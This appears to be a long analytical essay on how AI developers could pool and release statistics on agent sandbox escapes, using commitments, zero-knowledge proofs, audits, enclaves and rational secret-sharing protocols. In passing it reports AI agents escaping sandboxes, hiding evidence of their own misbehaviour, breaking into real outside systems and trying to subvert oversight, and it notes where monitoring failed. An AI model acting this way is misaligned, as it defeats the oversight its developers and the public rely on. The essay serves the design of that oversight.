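When E's monitoring software detects an escape, it writes a numbered, dated record, which is then digitally signed. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for that record, but anyone can check it. If E held the key, it could sign false records, so the key should belong to an outside evaluator or be stored in a chip that E can't read. E then can't alter or backdate a record, and a gap in the numbering would reveal a deletion.

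Before the computation, E publishes commitments to its records. A commitment hides a number but stops its owner from changing it later. One standard kind, due to Torben Pedersen, combines a count *x* with a random number *r* by computing 64^*x* × 122^*r* modulo 607. If E logged 12 escapes in the first half of the year and 8 in the second, and draws the random numbers 33 and 72, its commitments are 483 and 162. Nobody can work out the 12 from the 483 alone, because for every count from 0 to 100, exactly one random number from 0 to 100 gives 483. With a modulus this small, E could find another matching pair by trial and error and claim to have committed to a different count. Real systems use far larger numbers, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

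Multiplying two commitments adds the counts inside them. Here, 483 × 162 = 78,246, which leaves a remainder of 550 when divided by 607, and 550 is the commitment to 20 with the random number 105. Anyone can therefore calculate the commitment to E's total without learning the total.

E also has to show that it enters the same total in the computation. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the earlier sum, E split its 20 into the shares 96, 40, 71, 18 and 98. It now publishes a commitment to each share, choosing the random numbers so that the five commitments multiply to 550. It gives each rival the random number for that rival's share. Each rival checks its own share, and everyone checks the product. This works because powers of 64 and 122 repeat every 101 steps modulo 607, and 101 is the modulus for the shares. If E had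 split 5 instead of 20, it couldn't have made the product equal 550.

Further proofs must show that every record has a valid signature and that no count is negative. Modulo 101, an extra record of 86 escapes would act as −15 and reduce E's count from 20 to 5.

| Step | What it proves | What E can still do |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider signs each record | The record existed on that date and nobody has changed it since | Keep an escape out of the log |
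| E commits to its records | E fixed its counts before it saw the result or knew what an auditor would inspect | Commit to an incomplete log |
| E gives a zero-knowledge proof | E's input is the total of its signed records | Enter the total of an incomplete log |

Suppose E's monitor raises 20 alarms, all for real escapes, and the staff dismiss 15 as false alarms before anyone signs anything. The log then shows only five escapes but still passes every check. Signing the alarms before staff review them would prevent this, but E could still make the monitor less sensitive. An agent might also hide its own escape. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and it wants companies to protect the tools that record agents' actions as critical security infrastructure.

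### Audits and penalties

Misreporting doesn't pay if

probability that an audit catches it × penalty > gain from misreporting.

Suppose entering 5 instead of 20 is worth $2 million to E. If an audit has a 10 per cent chance of catching the lie, the penalty must exceed $20 million to deter it. If the chance is 50 per cent, the penalty must exceed $4 million.

Large lies are easier to catch. Suppose an auditor searches a random tenth of each developer's agent-hours, chosen after the developers have committed to their records. If E left out 15 escapes, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79 per cent, and a penalty of just over $2.5 million is enough. If the auditor recognises only half the escapes it looks at, the chance of catching E falls to 54 per cent and the penalty has to exceed about $3.7 million. A developer that left out a single escape would usually go undetected,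 but the omission would change the mean by only 0.2.

An auditor who finds an unlogged escape may not be able to tell whether the developer hid it or missed it. Penalising developers in either case would give them a reason to search properly, which would also help reduce shirking. But it would give them a reason to keep fewer logs, so the pool's rules must specify which logs to keep.

The pool's members could punish a liar by excluding it. In the earlier model, where each developer wants to learn more than its best-informed rival, E gains 16 by entering 0. If only contributors receive the result, E would lose 135 from a year's exclusion, so an audit with a 12 per cent chance of catching the lie is enough to deter it. But if the pool publishes its result, E would do better excluded, getting 117 outside the pool compared with 108 as an honest member. The model leaves out E's wish to look good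 to customers and regulators.

Losing a deposit is probably the most practical penalty for a voluntary pool. Each developer could place $20 million with a bank, under a contract that specifies which auditor's finding would forfeit it. A self-regulatory body like the one that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could fine or suspend members if they gave it that power. A regulator could fine a developer for a false report where a law covers the report, but existing reporting rules leave out many incidents. Government buyers could refuse contracts to developers caught lying.

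Evaluators can raise the chance of detection, but they generally can't impose the penalty. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority seems right and applies to any evaluator that works by invitation. A contract among five developers would help, since no single developer could then dismiss the auditor.

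### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone who signs a developer's incident count needs to see its logs and talk to the staff who keep them. Until recently, outsiders rarely had that access. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators whose role would include reporting incidents.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. However, Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

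The redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains its main conclusions but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their own terms.

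| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert oversight, including during internal use | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
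| Transluce: six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | It can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

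For a pooled statistic, the limits on publication matter less than the limits on scope. An evaluator can check E's count without publishing anything. It signs the commitment to 20, and the protocol checks the signature without revealing the number. But none of the four published scopes at OpenAI includes certifying a count of sandbox escapes. Apollo's work on internal use comes closest, but covers only attempts at subversion. A reviewer who can't read staff messages could also miss an escape that engineers discussed but never logged. The pool would need its own agreement with each developer, naming the logs the evaluator may search and letting it question anyone who handles incidents.

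An audit would also need a precise claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify. A count of escapes under a written definition is much easier to check than a statement that a model is safe.

If developers trusted one evaluator enough, they could skip MPC. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could presumably average four incident rates as well, but a single break-in at the evaluator could then expose every developer's figure. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. With MPC, a different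 evaluator could certify each developer's input, and no organisation would need to hold all five inputs.

### What companies missed in their own records

An honest count of incidents can easily be too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. While gathering material for METR, staff discovered a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then ran an initial scan of about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

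A pool that ran in July would have received the uncorrected count of three, with valid signatures and proofs. The count was corrected because an outsider had asked for the data, which is a good reason for evaluators to request raw transcripts instead of reviewing a finished list of incidents.

METR has also raised doubts about the monitoring itself. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from the company's internal report, before METR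 had employee-like access. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

If the pool relied on developers' own counts, the developer with the weakest monitoring would look safer than it is. According to METR, outside testers spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic, and later at OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities both times. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's document, also mentions an eleven-month gap in a classifier that Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier. Other companies probably have similar problems, but there is more evidence about Anthropic's monitoring than about that of less open companies because Anthropic published these problems itself or let METR publish them.

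### Counting inside a secure enclave

Some developers may not want an evaluator to read their logs. They could instead use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The enclave could run an agreed program over E's raw logs and sign the number of escapes it finds. The hardware signs a statement of which program is running inside, and anyone relying on the result can check that statement.

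*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 test of a related arrangement. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They aimed to test a company's model on a government's questions without either side seeing the other's secrets.

Each organisation put its material on its own server, along with a mock version for developing and testing the code. A researcher submitted the evaluation code, and both organisations reviewed and signed it. They then sent the encrypted model and questions to an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

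The setup hid the model's weights from the Institute and the questions from Anthropic. Anthropic could read the evaluation code, and the researcher could see the model's architecture. The pilot put neither side's secrets at risk, because it used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five questions from a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to move the data, run the code and return the result.

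The pilot therefore showed that two organisations could jointly approve a computation, but it didn't test whether an enclave could protect something valuable. Trask and colleagues note that large models would need clusters of chips, and the timing of communication between the chips might leak information. Users also have to trust whoever checks the hardware's signed statements. A program that counts escapes in logs might not need a cluster, unless it used a large model to recognise them.

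The pilot also did not address whether a company supplies the right material. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) lists safeguards against deleting a model's logs or substituting a different model as possible additions to future versions. If E deletes the records of 15 escapes before sending its logs, the enclave will correctly count the remaining five. To prevent this, the monitoring system would have to send each record to the enclave, or cryptographically commit to the record, as soon as it was created.

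### Checks that need no logs

Developers could also test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's explanation that its tests put models in difficult simulated situations instead of ordinary use. Such tests could replace a self-reported figure such as the share of attacks that defeat a model's safeguards, but they can't show how many escapes a company had last year.

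With five developers, each model would have four rival testers. Suppose a standard set of attacks defeats D's model 10 per cent of the time. Three honest testers report 9, 10 and 11 per cent, and a hostile one reports 40. The mean is 17.5 but the median is 10.5, so one hostile tester does little damage if the median is used. If two testers report 40 and the honest ones report 10 and 11, the median rises to 25.5.

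Exaggeration is fairly easy to catch, because others can rerun any attack that a tester claims was successful. Leniency is harder to catch, because two developers could agree to test each other's models less thoroughly, and a weak effort would look like a safe model. A neutral organisation that chose the attacks and reran a sample would help with both problems. It would also need to check that D had supplied the model its customers use and not a more cautious one.

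Peer prediction pays people for reports that nobody can verify, according to how well they fit other people's reports. The bet described earlier, for the question of whether an odd number of developers have rates above 5, works this way. Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is all five developers always declaring a rate at or below 5, which earns each of them 1.01 for certain. The announced result is then worthless, but a developer can still guess the answer with at least an even chance of being right, which is worth at least 0.5. Each therefore gets at least 1.51, compared with about 1 when everyone is honest.

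A common fix is to subtract a payment for agreement that would happen anyway. Suppose A and B each try the same 100 attacks on D's model and report which succeed. The pool pays them 1 if they agree about a randomly chosen attack, and takes back 1 if A's report on one attack matches B's report on a different one. If both report that every attack failed, they now earn 1 − 1 = 0. If half the attacks succeed, accurate reports earn about 0.5. If only one in 100 succeeds, accurate reports earn about 0.02, because A's and B's reports on different attacks nearly always match.

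The method rewards careful testing only weakly, and it rewards collusion far more. If A and B agree to report that every odd-numbered attack succeeded, they earn about 0.5 without testing anything. Such a scheme would be hard to organise among hundreds of strangers, but not among five companies that already meet. The method also lacks a second observer for sandbox escapes, since only E sees E's logs. The five developers would do better to spend the money on an auditor.

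## Releasing the result: the Halpern–Teague theorems

Even if an auditor has certified all five inputs, the developers still have to release the result. Each holds one partial sum, and the partial sums together give the total. This makes each partial sum a share of a secret, so theorems about recovering a shared secret apply directly to this last step.

Halpern and Teague showed that developers are still tempted to withhold their messages even if they must all send at the same moment. In the earlier example, E waited until it had the other four partial sums and then stopped. Sending simultaneously prevents this, because no developer can see the others' messages before deciding whether to send its own, but it doesn't remove the temptation to withhold.

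### Why a developer would withhold its partial sum

Suppose any three of the five partial sums are enough to compute the total. E has to decide whether to send its own without knowing what the others will do. A developer that withholds its partial sum can still use it to compute the total.

| Other developers that send | If E withholds | If E sends |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody learns the total | Nobody learns the total |
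| One | Nobody learns the total | The three that didn't send learn it, but E doesn't |
| Two | E and the two that didn't send learn it | Everyone learns it |
| Three or four | Everyone learns it | Everyone learns it |

E's message only gives information to others, so it never affects whether E learns the total. If E would rather its rivals didn't know the total, sending is worse than withholding in the two middle rows and makes no difference in the others. Withholding therefore weakly dominates sending. Everyone sending is still a Nash equilibrium, but any doubt about whether the others will send favours withholding.

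The additive scheme is worse because it needs all five partial sums. If the other four send theirs, E can withhold its own and be the only one to learn the total, so everyone sending isn't even an equilibrium. Gordon and Katz (2006), in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*, point out that nobody sending is an equilibrium in both kinds of scheme.

A developer might also send a false partial sum. Halpern and Teague rule this out by assuming that whoever issues the shares signs them. The commitments described earlier can also prevent this. If every developer has published commitments to its shares, anyone can multiply the five commitments to the shares that E holds and check E's partial sum against the product.

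### Three assumptions about payoffs

Halpern and Teague make three assumptions about what each party wants:

- **U1:** its payoff depends only on which parties learn the secret.
- **U2:** it prefers any outcome in which it learns the secret to any outcome in which it doesn't.
- **U3:** whether or not it learns the secret itself, it is better off if some of the others who would have learned it don't.

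U3, exclusivity, applies only when some rivals drop out of the group that learns the secret and nobody joins it. It leaves open whether E would rather A alone learned the total or B and C both did, so E may mind one particular rival much more than the rest.

D satisfies all three assumptions if it values the result at 10 and loses 1 for each rival that learns it. If it loses 3 for each rival, it prefers nobody learning the result to everyone learning it, which violates U2.

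Under U1, a developer that withholds can't face a fine, exclusion from next year's pool or a reputation for wrecking the computation. Any of these could make sending the better choice, so the theorems apply only to a single computation among developers who can't reward or punish one another outside it.

### Why a known deadline fails

Halpern and Teague call a protocol practical if following it is a Nash equilibrium that survives the iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. This procedure deletes every party's weakly dominated strategies, then repeats the step on the smaller game that remains, and so on. In the game from Katz described earlier, it deletes C and then C′, so the equilibrium that gave each player 10 doesn't survive.

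The impossibility theorem is that, under U1 to U3, no practical protocol with a commonly known limit on its length lets anyone learn the secret. A limit is commonly known if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

The argument works backwards from the last round. Suppose the developers agree that the release will take at most ten rounds. In round ten, nobody can reward a developer for sending or punish it for withholding, so no developer sends. Everyone can foresee this, so round nine becomes the last round that matters, and nobody sends then either. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every round before it. Halpern and Teague compare this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who know how many times they will play have no reason to cooperate even once.

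Releasing the total a few digits at a time doesn't help. Halpern and Teague prove a second version of the theorem in which a party can hold partial information, such as the first half of the result. It covers the joint computation of any function that isn't constant. Its slightly different payoff assumptions are that more information never hurts the party that gets it, that information that benefits one party harms the others, and that whether a piece of information is useful to a party doesn't depend on what the others know. The theorem applied to all the standard MPC protocols at the time, and to every protocol for the fair exchange of secrets that Halpern and Teague could find, because they all had a known limit on their length.

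### Where the proof is harder than the sketch

At each step, the procedure can delete a strategy only if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better against the strategies that are still left. Withholding beats sending only when the right number of other developers send at the same moment, as in the middle rows of the table. If an earlier step had deleted the strategies in which they do so, withholding would only tie with sending, and sending would survive. Halpern and Teague therefore had to show that those strategies last long enough, which took an almost complete account of which strategies the procedure deletes and when.

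The account contains some odd cases for groups of three or four. Suppose A, B and C need all three shares to recover a secret. A has them all and knows that B does too, but thinks C may have only its own. A doesn't want to send C anything, but staying completely silent is also a mistake, because B may not realise that A already has the secret and might still send C something useful. A does better to tell B that it has the secret, so the procedure deletes strategies in which A keeps quiet.

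It isn't clear that iterated deletion is the right test. Kol and Naor show in *Games For Exchanging Information* that some plainly bad strategies survive it in games with no fixed end. One is to send a share in the first round and then stay silent for ever. It survives because the other parties could conceivably reward it, for example by sending their shares in round two only to a party that sent one in round one. Halpern and Teague also note that their impossibility theorem doesn't hold under some other refinements of Nash equilibrium, including one that allows for small mistakes by the other players. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a release step with a known end, but real developers might still complete one, especially if each was confident that the others would send their shares.

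### A protocol with no known end

The developers need a protocol in which nobody knows in advance which round will reveal the result. Halpern and Teague create this uncertainty with coin tosses. Their basic protocol is for three parties who need all three shares.

In a first attempt at such a protocol, A, B and C each toss a fair coin in private and send their shares if it lands heads. They then reveal their coins. If someone tossed heads but sent nothing, the others stop for good. Otherwise, unless everyone has learned the secret, they get fresh shares and try again. If A tosses heads and withholds its share, it learns the secret alone only if B and C both tossed heads, which happens with probability 1/4. Otherwise, B and C catch A and nobody learns the secret.

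This version fails when exactly two coins land heads. The developer that tossed tails receives two shares, adds its own and learns the secret without breaking any rule. It then has no reason to continue. To avoid this, the full protocol uses the exclusive-or of three secret bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Each attempt has five steps:

1. The developers receive fresh signed shares of the secret.
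2. Each developer picks a secret bit, which is 1 with probability *α*. It splits this into two random-looking bits whose exclusive-or is the original, and sends one to each rival.
3. The developers form a circle. Each one takes the exclusive-or of its own bit and the piece it received from the next developer, and sends the answer to the previous one. All three can now work out the exclusive-or of the three secret bits.
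4. If the exclusive-or is 1, each developer whose own bit is 1 sends its share to the others.
5. The developers start again if the exclusive-or is 0 and nobody sent a share, or if it is 1 and exactly one developer did. In any other case they stop, because either everyone has the secret or someone has cheated. They also stop if an expected message doesn't arrive.

Suppose A picks 1 while B and C pick 0. C splits its 0 into two 1s and sends one each to A and B. B sends A the exclusive-or of this piece and its own 0, which is 1. A now has 1s from B and C as well as its own. Their exclusive-or is 1, so A knows that an odd number of the secret bits are 1. B and C reach the same answer from the messages they receive. A sends its share, but B and C don't, so nobody has all three shares and they start again.

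With *α* = 0.3, an honest attempt can go four ways:

| Developers with a 1 | Exclusive-or | Who sends a share | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | All three | Everyone learns the secret | 2.7% |
| Two | 0 | Nobody | Start again | 18.9% |
| One | 1 | That developer | Start again | 44.1% |
| None | 0 | Nobody | Start again | 34.3% |

In every case, either all three developers learn the secret or none does.

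### How biased the coins must be

A developer has a chance to gain by withholding only when its own bit and the exclusive-or are both 1. If A is in this position, B's and C's bits must match. Either both are 1, and A can learn the secret alone by withholding, or both are 0, and neither will send anything. From A's point of view, the probability that both are 1 is

*p* = *α*² / (*α*² + (1 − *α*)²).

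If A withholds and B and C have 0s, they notice that a share is missing and stop, so nobody learns the secret. If A sends its share, everyone learns the secret sooner or later. A therefore does best by sending if

*p* × (value of learning alone) + (1 − *p*) × (value if nobody learns) < (value if everyone learns).

Suppose each developer values learning the secret alone at 5, everyone learning it at 1, and nobody learning it at 0. The condition becomes 5*p* < 1, so *p* must be below 1/5. Then *α*²/(1 − *α*)² must be below 1/4, so *α*/(1 − *α*) must be below 1/2 and *α* below 1/3.

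At *α* = 0.3, *p* is 0.155, and withholding is worth 0.78 on average, compared with 1 for sending. All three bits are 1 with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so the developers need 37 attempts on average. Each attempt takes five rounds, one for each step, for an average total of about 185 rounds.

More generally, if nobody learning the secret is worth 0 and learning it alone is worth *v* times as much as everyone learning it, *α* must be below 1/(1 + √(*v* − 1)). The expected number of rounds is 5/*α*³, so it rises steeply with *v*:

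| Value of learning alone, if everyone learning is worth 1 | *α* must be below | Expected rounds, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.667 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 135 |
| 20 | 0.187 | 770 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 6,600 |

The first row applies to D in a pool of three if D values the result at 10 and loses 1 for each rival that learns it. D then gets 10 if it alone learns the result and 8 if both rivals learn it too, a ratio of 1.25.

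Even the last row looks manageable for an annual statistic. If a round took a tenth of a second, 185 rounds would take 19 seconds and 6,600 would take 11 minutes. Producing fresh shares for each attempt would take more time, but the developers' computers could run the process unattended.

However, the developers can't set a time limit. At *α* = 0.3, about one run in ten lasts longer than 420 rounds. Fewer than one in 200 would reach a limit of 1,000 rounds, but everyone would know the limit existed, so the backward argument would apply from round 1,000. A real company might well ignore a deadline it would almost certainly never reach, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that following the protocol was its best choice.

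### Other ways to cheat

A developer could try to cheat at an earlier step. If A used a coin that came up 1 more often, the chance that B's and C's bits were both 1 would stay the same, because B and C choose their bits independently. If A refused to send its bits in step 2 or 3, the others would stop. If A sent a wrong bit in step 3 so that C miscalculated the exclusive-or, at most one of B and C would send its share, and A needs both.

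A stays honest because it fears that B and C will stop for good. But after noticing that someone had cheated, B and C would still want the result and might prefer to try again. If A expected this, it would have little to fear. The developers should therefore probably have their software delete the shares automatically after a failed attempt. Fining the culprit would also be hard, because when A withholds and the other two have 0s, B can't tell whether A or C cheated, and C can't tell whether A or B did.

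For larger groups, Halpern and Teague divide the parties into three teams, each with a leader. If the five developers need all five partial sums, A and B could form one team, C and D another, and E the third. B would give its partial sum to A, and D would give its to C. A, C and E would then run the three-party protocol, sending their whole team's partial sums whenever the protocol required it. Gordon and Katz object that this creates another equilibrium, in which the three leaders pool their partial sums and keep the result to themselves. Competitors would probably refuse to rely on a rival as their leader. Halpern and Teague also claimed that no protocol of any length could work for two parties, which Gordon and Katz later disproved.

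### From a shared secret to a joint computation

In the three-party protocol, a trusted issuer has to provide new shares for every attempt. For a joint computation, Halpern and Teague replace this issuer with MPC. They start from a 1987 protocol by Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson, which keeps every intermediate value secret-shared until the end, and replace its ordinary release step with the coin protocol. Zero-knowledge proofs replace the signatures on the shares and also make the parties follow the instructions.

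The resulting theorem shows that a practical randomised protocol exists for any yes-or-no function that is NCC, meaning that each party would tell a trusted centre the truth if the others did. The protocol's expected running time is constant. There must be at least three parties, and their payoffs must satisfy the assumptions of the second impossibility theorem. Each party must also prefer learning the result to not learning it, at least when nobody discovers anyone else's private input. The proof relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

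A mean of five incident rates meets only some of the conditions:

| Condition | Does the mean of five incident rates meet it? |
|---|---|
| At least three parties | Yes |
| One-way functions exist | Almost certainly, and most cryptography already assumes it |
| NCC function | No, because a liar can correct the mean for its own lie |
| Yes-or-no result | No, though Halpern and Teague expected to be able to extend the theorem |
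| Synchrony, so that nobody sees a round's messages before sending its own | Not over an ordinary internet connection |
| Payoffs known well enough to set *α* | Roughly |
| Payoffs that depend only on what the parties learn | No, if developers care about customers and regulators |

The mean's failure to be NCC is serious because the coin protocol doesn't prevent false inputs. E could enter 0 instead of 20, follow every later instruction and help release a false mean. If outsiders certify the inputs, the developers' honesty no longer has to depend on the function. They can then treat the true total as an ordinary shared secret and release it with the secret-sharing version of the protocol. Alternatively, they could ask whether at least three rates are above 5, which is equivalent to asking whether the median is above 5. This yes-or-no question is NCC.

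Synchrony is harder to arrange. As Gordon and Katz observe, if parties can wait to see what the others send, everyone waits and nobody sends anything. Publishing commitments to the partial sums first doesn't solve this, because one developer must still open its commitment last, and it can refuse. Halpern and Teague conjectured that no practical protocol exists without synchrony, and Desmedt and Slinko later proved a version of this for parties who act in turn.

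Katz considers it a strong assumption that the players know one another's payoffs. Halpern and Teague, answering a similar concern, say the designer needs to know only enough to make *α* sufficiently small. At *α* = 0.09, a developer would withhold if being the only one to learn the result were worth more than about 103 times as much to it as everyone learning it. A cautious designer could allow for a ratio of 1,000 by setting *α* just above 0.03. The protocol would then take at least 173,000 rounds on average, or nearly five hours at a tenth of a second each. Since the figure is computed only yearly, the designer can leave a wide margin, and errors about payoffs then need not matter much.

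A Nash equilibrium also protects only against one developer cheating at a time. With a threshold of three, A, B and C could exchange partial sums in private and keep the result from D and E. If all three prefer that D and E don't learn it, none of them has a reason to object. Desmedt and Slinko give the same warning for two parties out of three.

### When developers don't mind rivals knowing

The impossibility theorem depends on U3. Without it, sending and withholding are equally good for E in every row of the first table, because E's message never affects what E learns. Withholding then no longer weakly dominates sending, so the backward argument can't start. Kol and Naor note that the problem is trivial if nobody tries to stop others from learning the result, because everyone can send their share.

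The coin protocol doesn't need U3. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues point out in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* that Halpern and Teague used this assumption only to prove impossibility. If learning the result alone is worth no more than everyone learning it, *v* is 1 and the limit on *α* rises to 1. The developers can then all send their partial sums at once, without coins.

Indifference is a weak basis for cooperation, since even a slight disadvantage to sending would lead a developer to withhold. But a slight benefit, such as C's interest in helping D avoid a serious escape, would lead it to send. Software that sends partial sums by default, with a modest fine for interfering with it, would probably be enough to get developers to cooperate.

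An average incident rate is probably close to this case. For more rivalrous results, such as a comparison of containment methods, the developers should take seriously the temptation to withhold and consider using the coins.

Coins can't help with a developer that would rather nobody learned the result. E might prefer that a mean not be published, since its rate of 20 is far above everyone else's. The condition for honesty then fails for every small *α*, because being caught gives E the outcome it prefers. The other developers need to be able to finish without E, which they can't do if the release requires all five partial sums. A threshold of four would let A, B, C and D recover the total. It would also let any four developers reconstruct the fifth one's input, but they could work that out from an exact mean anyway.

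## Choosing a release protocol

Halpern and Teague's coin protocol needs at least three parties who all send their messages at the same time. It protects against only one party cheating at a time, and its designer must have some idea of the payoffs. Later protocols relax these conditions but usually add others. The developers can also avoid most of the difficulty by giving the last message to an outsider.

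### Hiding the real attempt among fakes

Halpern and Teague claimed that no protocol could work for two parties. Gordon and Katz found that this argument assumed the issuer always hands out shares of the true secret. In their protocol, the issuer does so in each attempt only with probability *β*, and otherwise hands out shares of a value that can't be the answer.

Suppose A and E run a pool by themselves, so the total is 22. Everyone knows the total is at most 100, and the arithmetic is modulo 211, so any value from 101 to 210 must be fake. A receives the share 180. In a real attempt, E receives 53, because 180 + 53 = 233 = 211 + 22. In a fake attempt, E might receive 181, which gives 361 − 211 = 150. A can't tell from its 180 whether the attempt is real. Both send their shares at the same moment and try again if the value is fake. If either fails to send, the other stops for good.

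A developer that withholds its share learns the total alone with probability *β*. Otherwise, nobody ever learns it. Sending is therefore better if

value if everyone learns > *β* × (value of learning alone) + (1 − *β*) × (value if nobody learns).

With the earlier payoffs of 1, 5 and 0, this becomes 1 > 5*β*, so *β* must be below 1/5 and Gordon and Katz's protocol needs more than five attempts on average. At *β* = 0.15, withholding has an expected payoff of 0.75 and the average is 6.7 attempts. With the same payoffs, the coin protocol needs at least 27 attempts on average. If learning alone were worth 100 times as much as everyone learning, Gordon and Katz's protocol would need an average of at least 100 attempts and the coin protocol about 1,300.

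The protocol works for any number of parties and any threshold, and it doesn't need the team leaders that larger groups required before. The developers can replace the trusted issuer with MPC. In each attempt, the MPC tosses a hidden coin to decide whether to give out fresh shares of the total or of a fake value. Gordon and Katz acknowledge that this is inefficient, but developers computing one figure a year could manage seven small computations.

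### Colluding developers and unknown payoffs

Abraham and colleagues extended the idea to coalitions. They mention rival companies computing means and medians as an application. They call an equilibrium *k*-resilient if no coalition of up to *k* parties can deviate together in a way that makes even one member better off. This standard is demanding but sensible for companies, since the member that gains could pay the others for their help.

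Their results depend on how many shares of the result the parties need to recover it. For five developers with the payoffs above, they are:

| Largest coalition | Shares needed | Average attempts | Must the designer know the payoffs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 2 or 3 | 2 | No |
| Two developers | 3 | 2 | Barely |
| Three developers | 4 or 5 | At least 5 | Yes |
| Four developers | 5 | At least 5 | Yes |

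The protocol in the first row can be used without knowing the developers' payoffs because they don't need every share to recover the total. Suppose any three shares are enough, half the attempts are fake, and E withholds its share. In a real attempt, the other four still learn the total, so E hasn't kept it from anyone. In a fake attempt, they notice that a share is missing and stop, so E never learns the total. E therefore gains nothing by withholding, even if it would value learning the total alone a million times as much as everyone learning it.

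Two colluding developers can't keep the total from the other three by withholding their shares, but they could try to confuse the others by sending false ones. With these payoffs, a false share must have less than a 1/9 chance of passing the checks. Ordinary cryptographic checks easily meet this, so the designer needs only a very rough idea of the payoffs.

With only two developers, there are no spare shares. Whatever *β* the designer chooses, a developer will withhold its share if learning the statistic alone is worth more than 1/*β* times what it is worth to that developer for both to learn it. Asharov and Lindell, in *Utility dependence in correct and fair rational secret sharing*, prove that no single two-party protocol works for all payoffs, but that one can when there are more parties.

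These protocols stop when someone withholds, which is exactly what E wants if it would rather nobody learned the mean. Abraham and colleagues therefore also consider parties whose behaviour the designer can't predict. With cryptography, *n* developers can tolerate *t* unpredictable parties and a coalition of *k* self-interested ones if

2(*t* + *k*) < *n*.

Five developers can thus tolerate one of each, but the designer must know the payoffs to decide how strong the cryptography has to be. A designer who doesn't know them needs 3(*t* + *k*) to be less than *n*, so five developers could tolerate only one or the other. In both cases, the others can continue without an unpredictable party's share, so E can't block the result alone. However, Abraham and colleagues count a result as correct even if up to *t* of the inputs are false. That standard is reasonable in a large survey, but E alone can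 cut the mean of five from 8 to 4 by entering 0, so the developers would still need certified inputs.

*Rationality and Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Party Computation*, by Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos, also combines self-interested parties with malicious ones. With five developers, its protocol needs three shares to recover the result and tolerates one malicious developer. If A and B were both malicious, they could give their shares to C, which could then recover the result and leave, while D and E would have only two shares between them.

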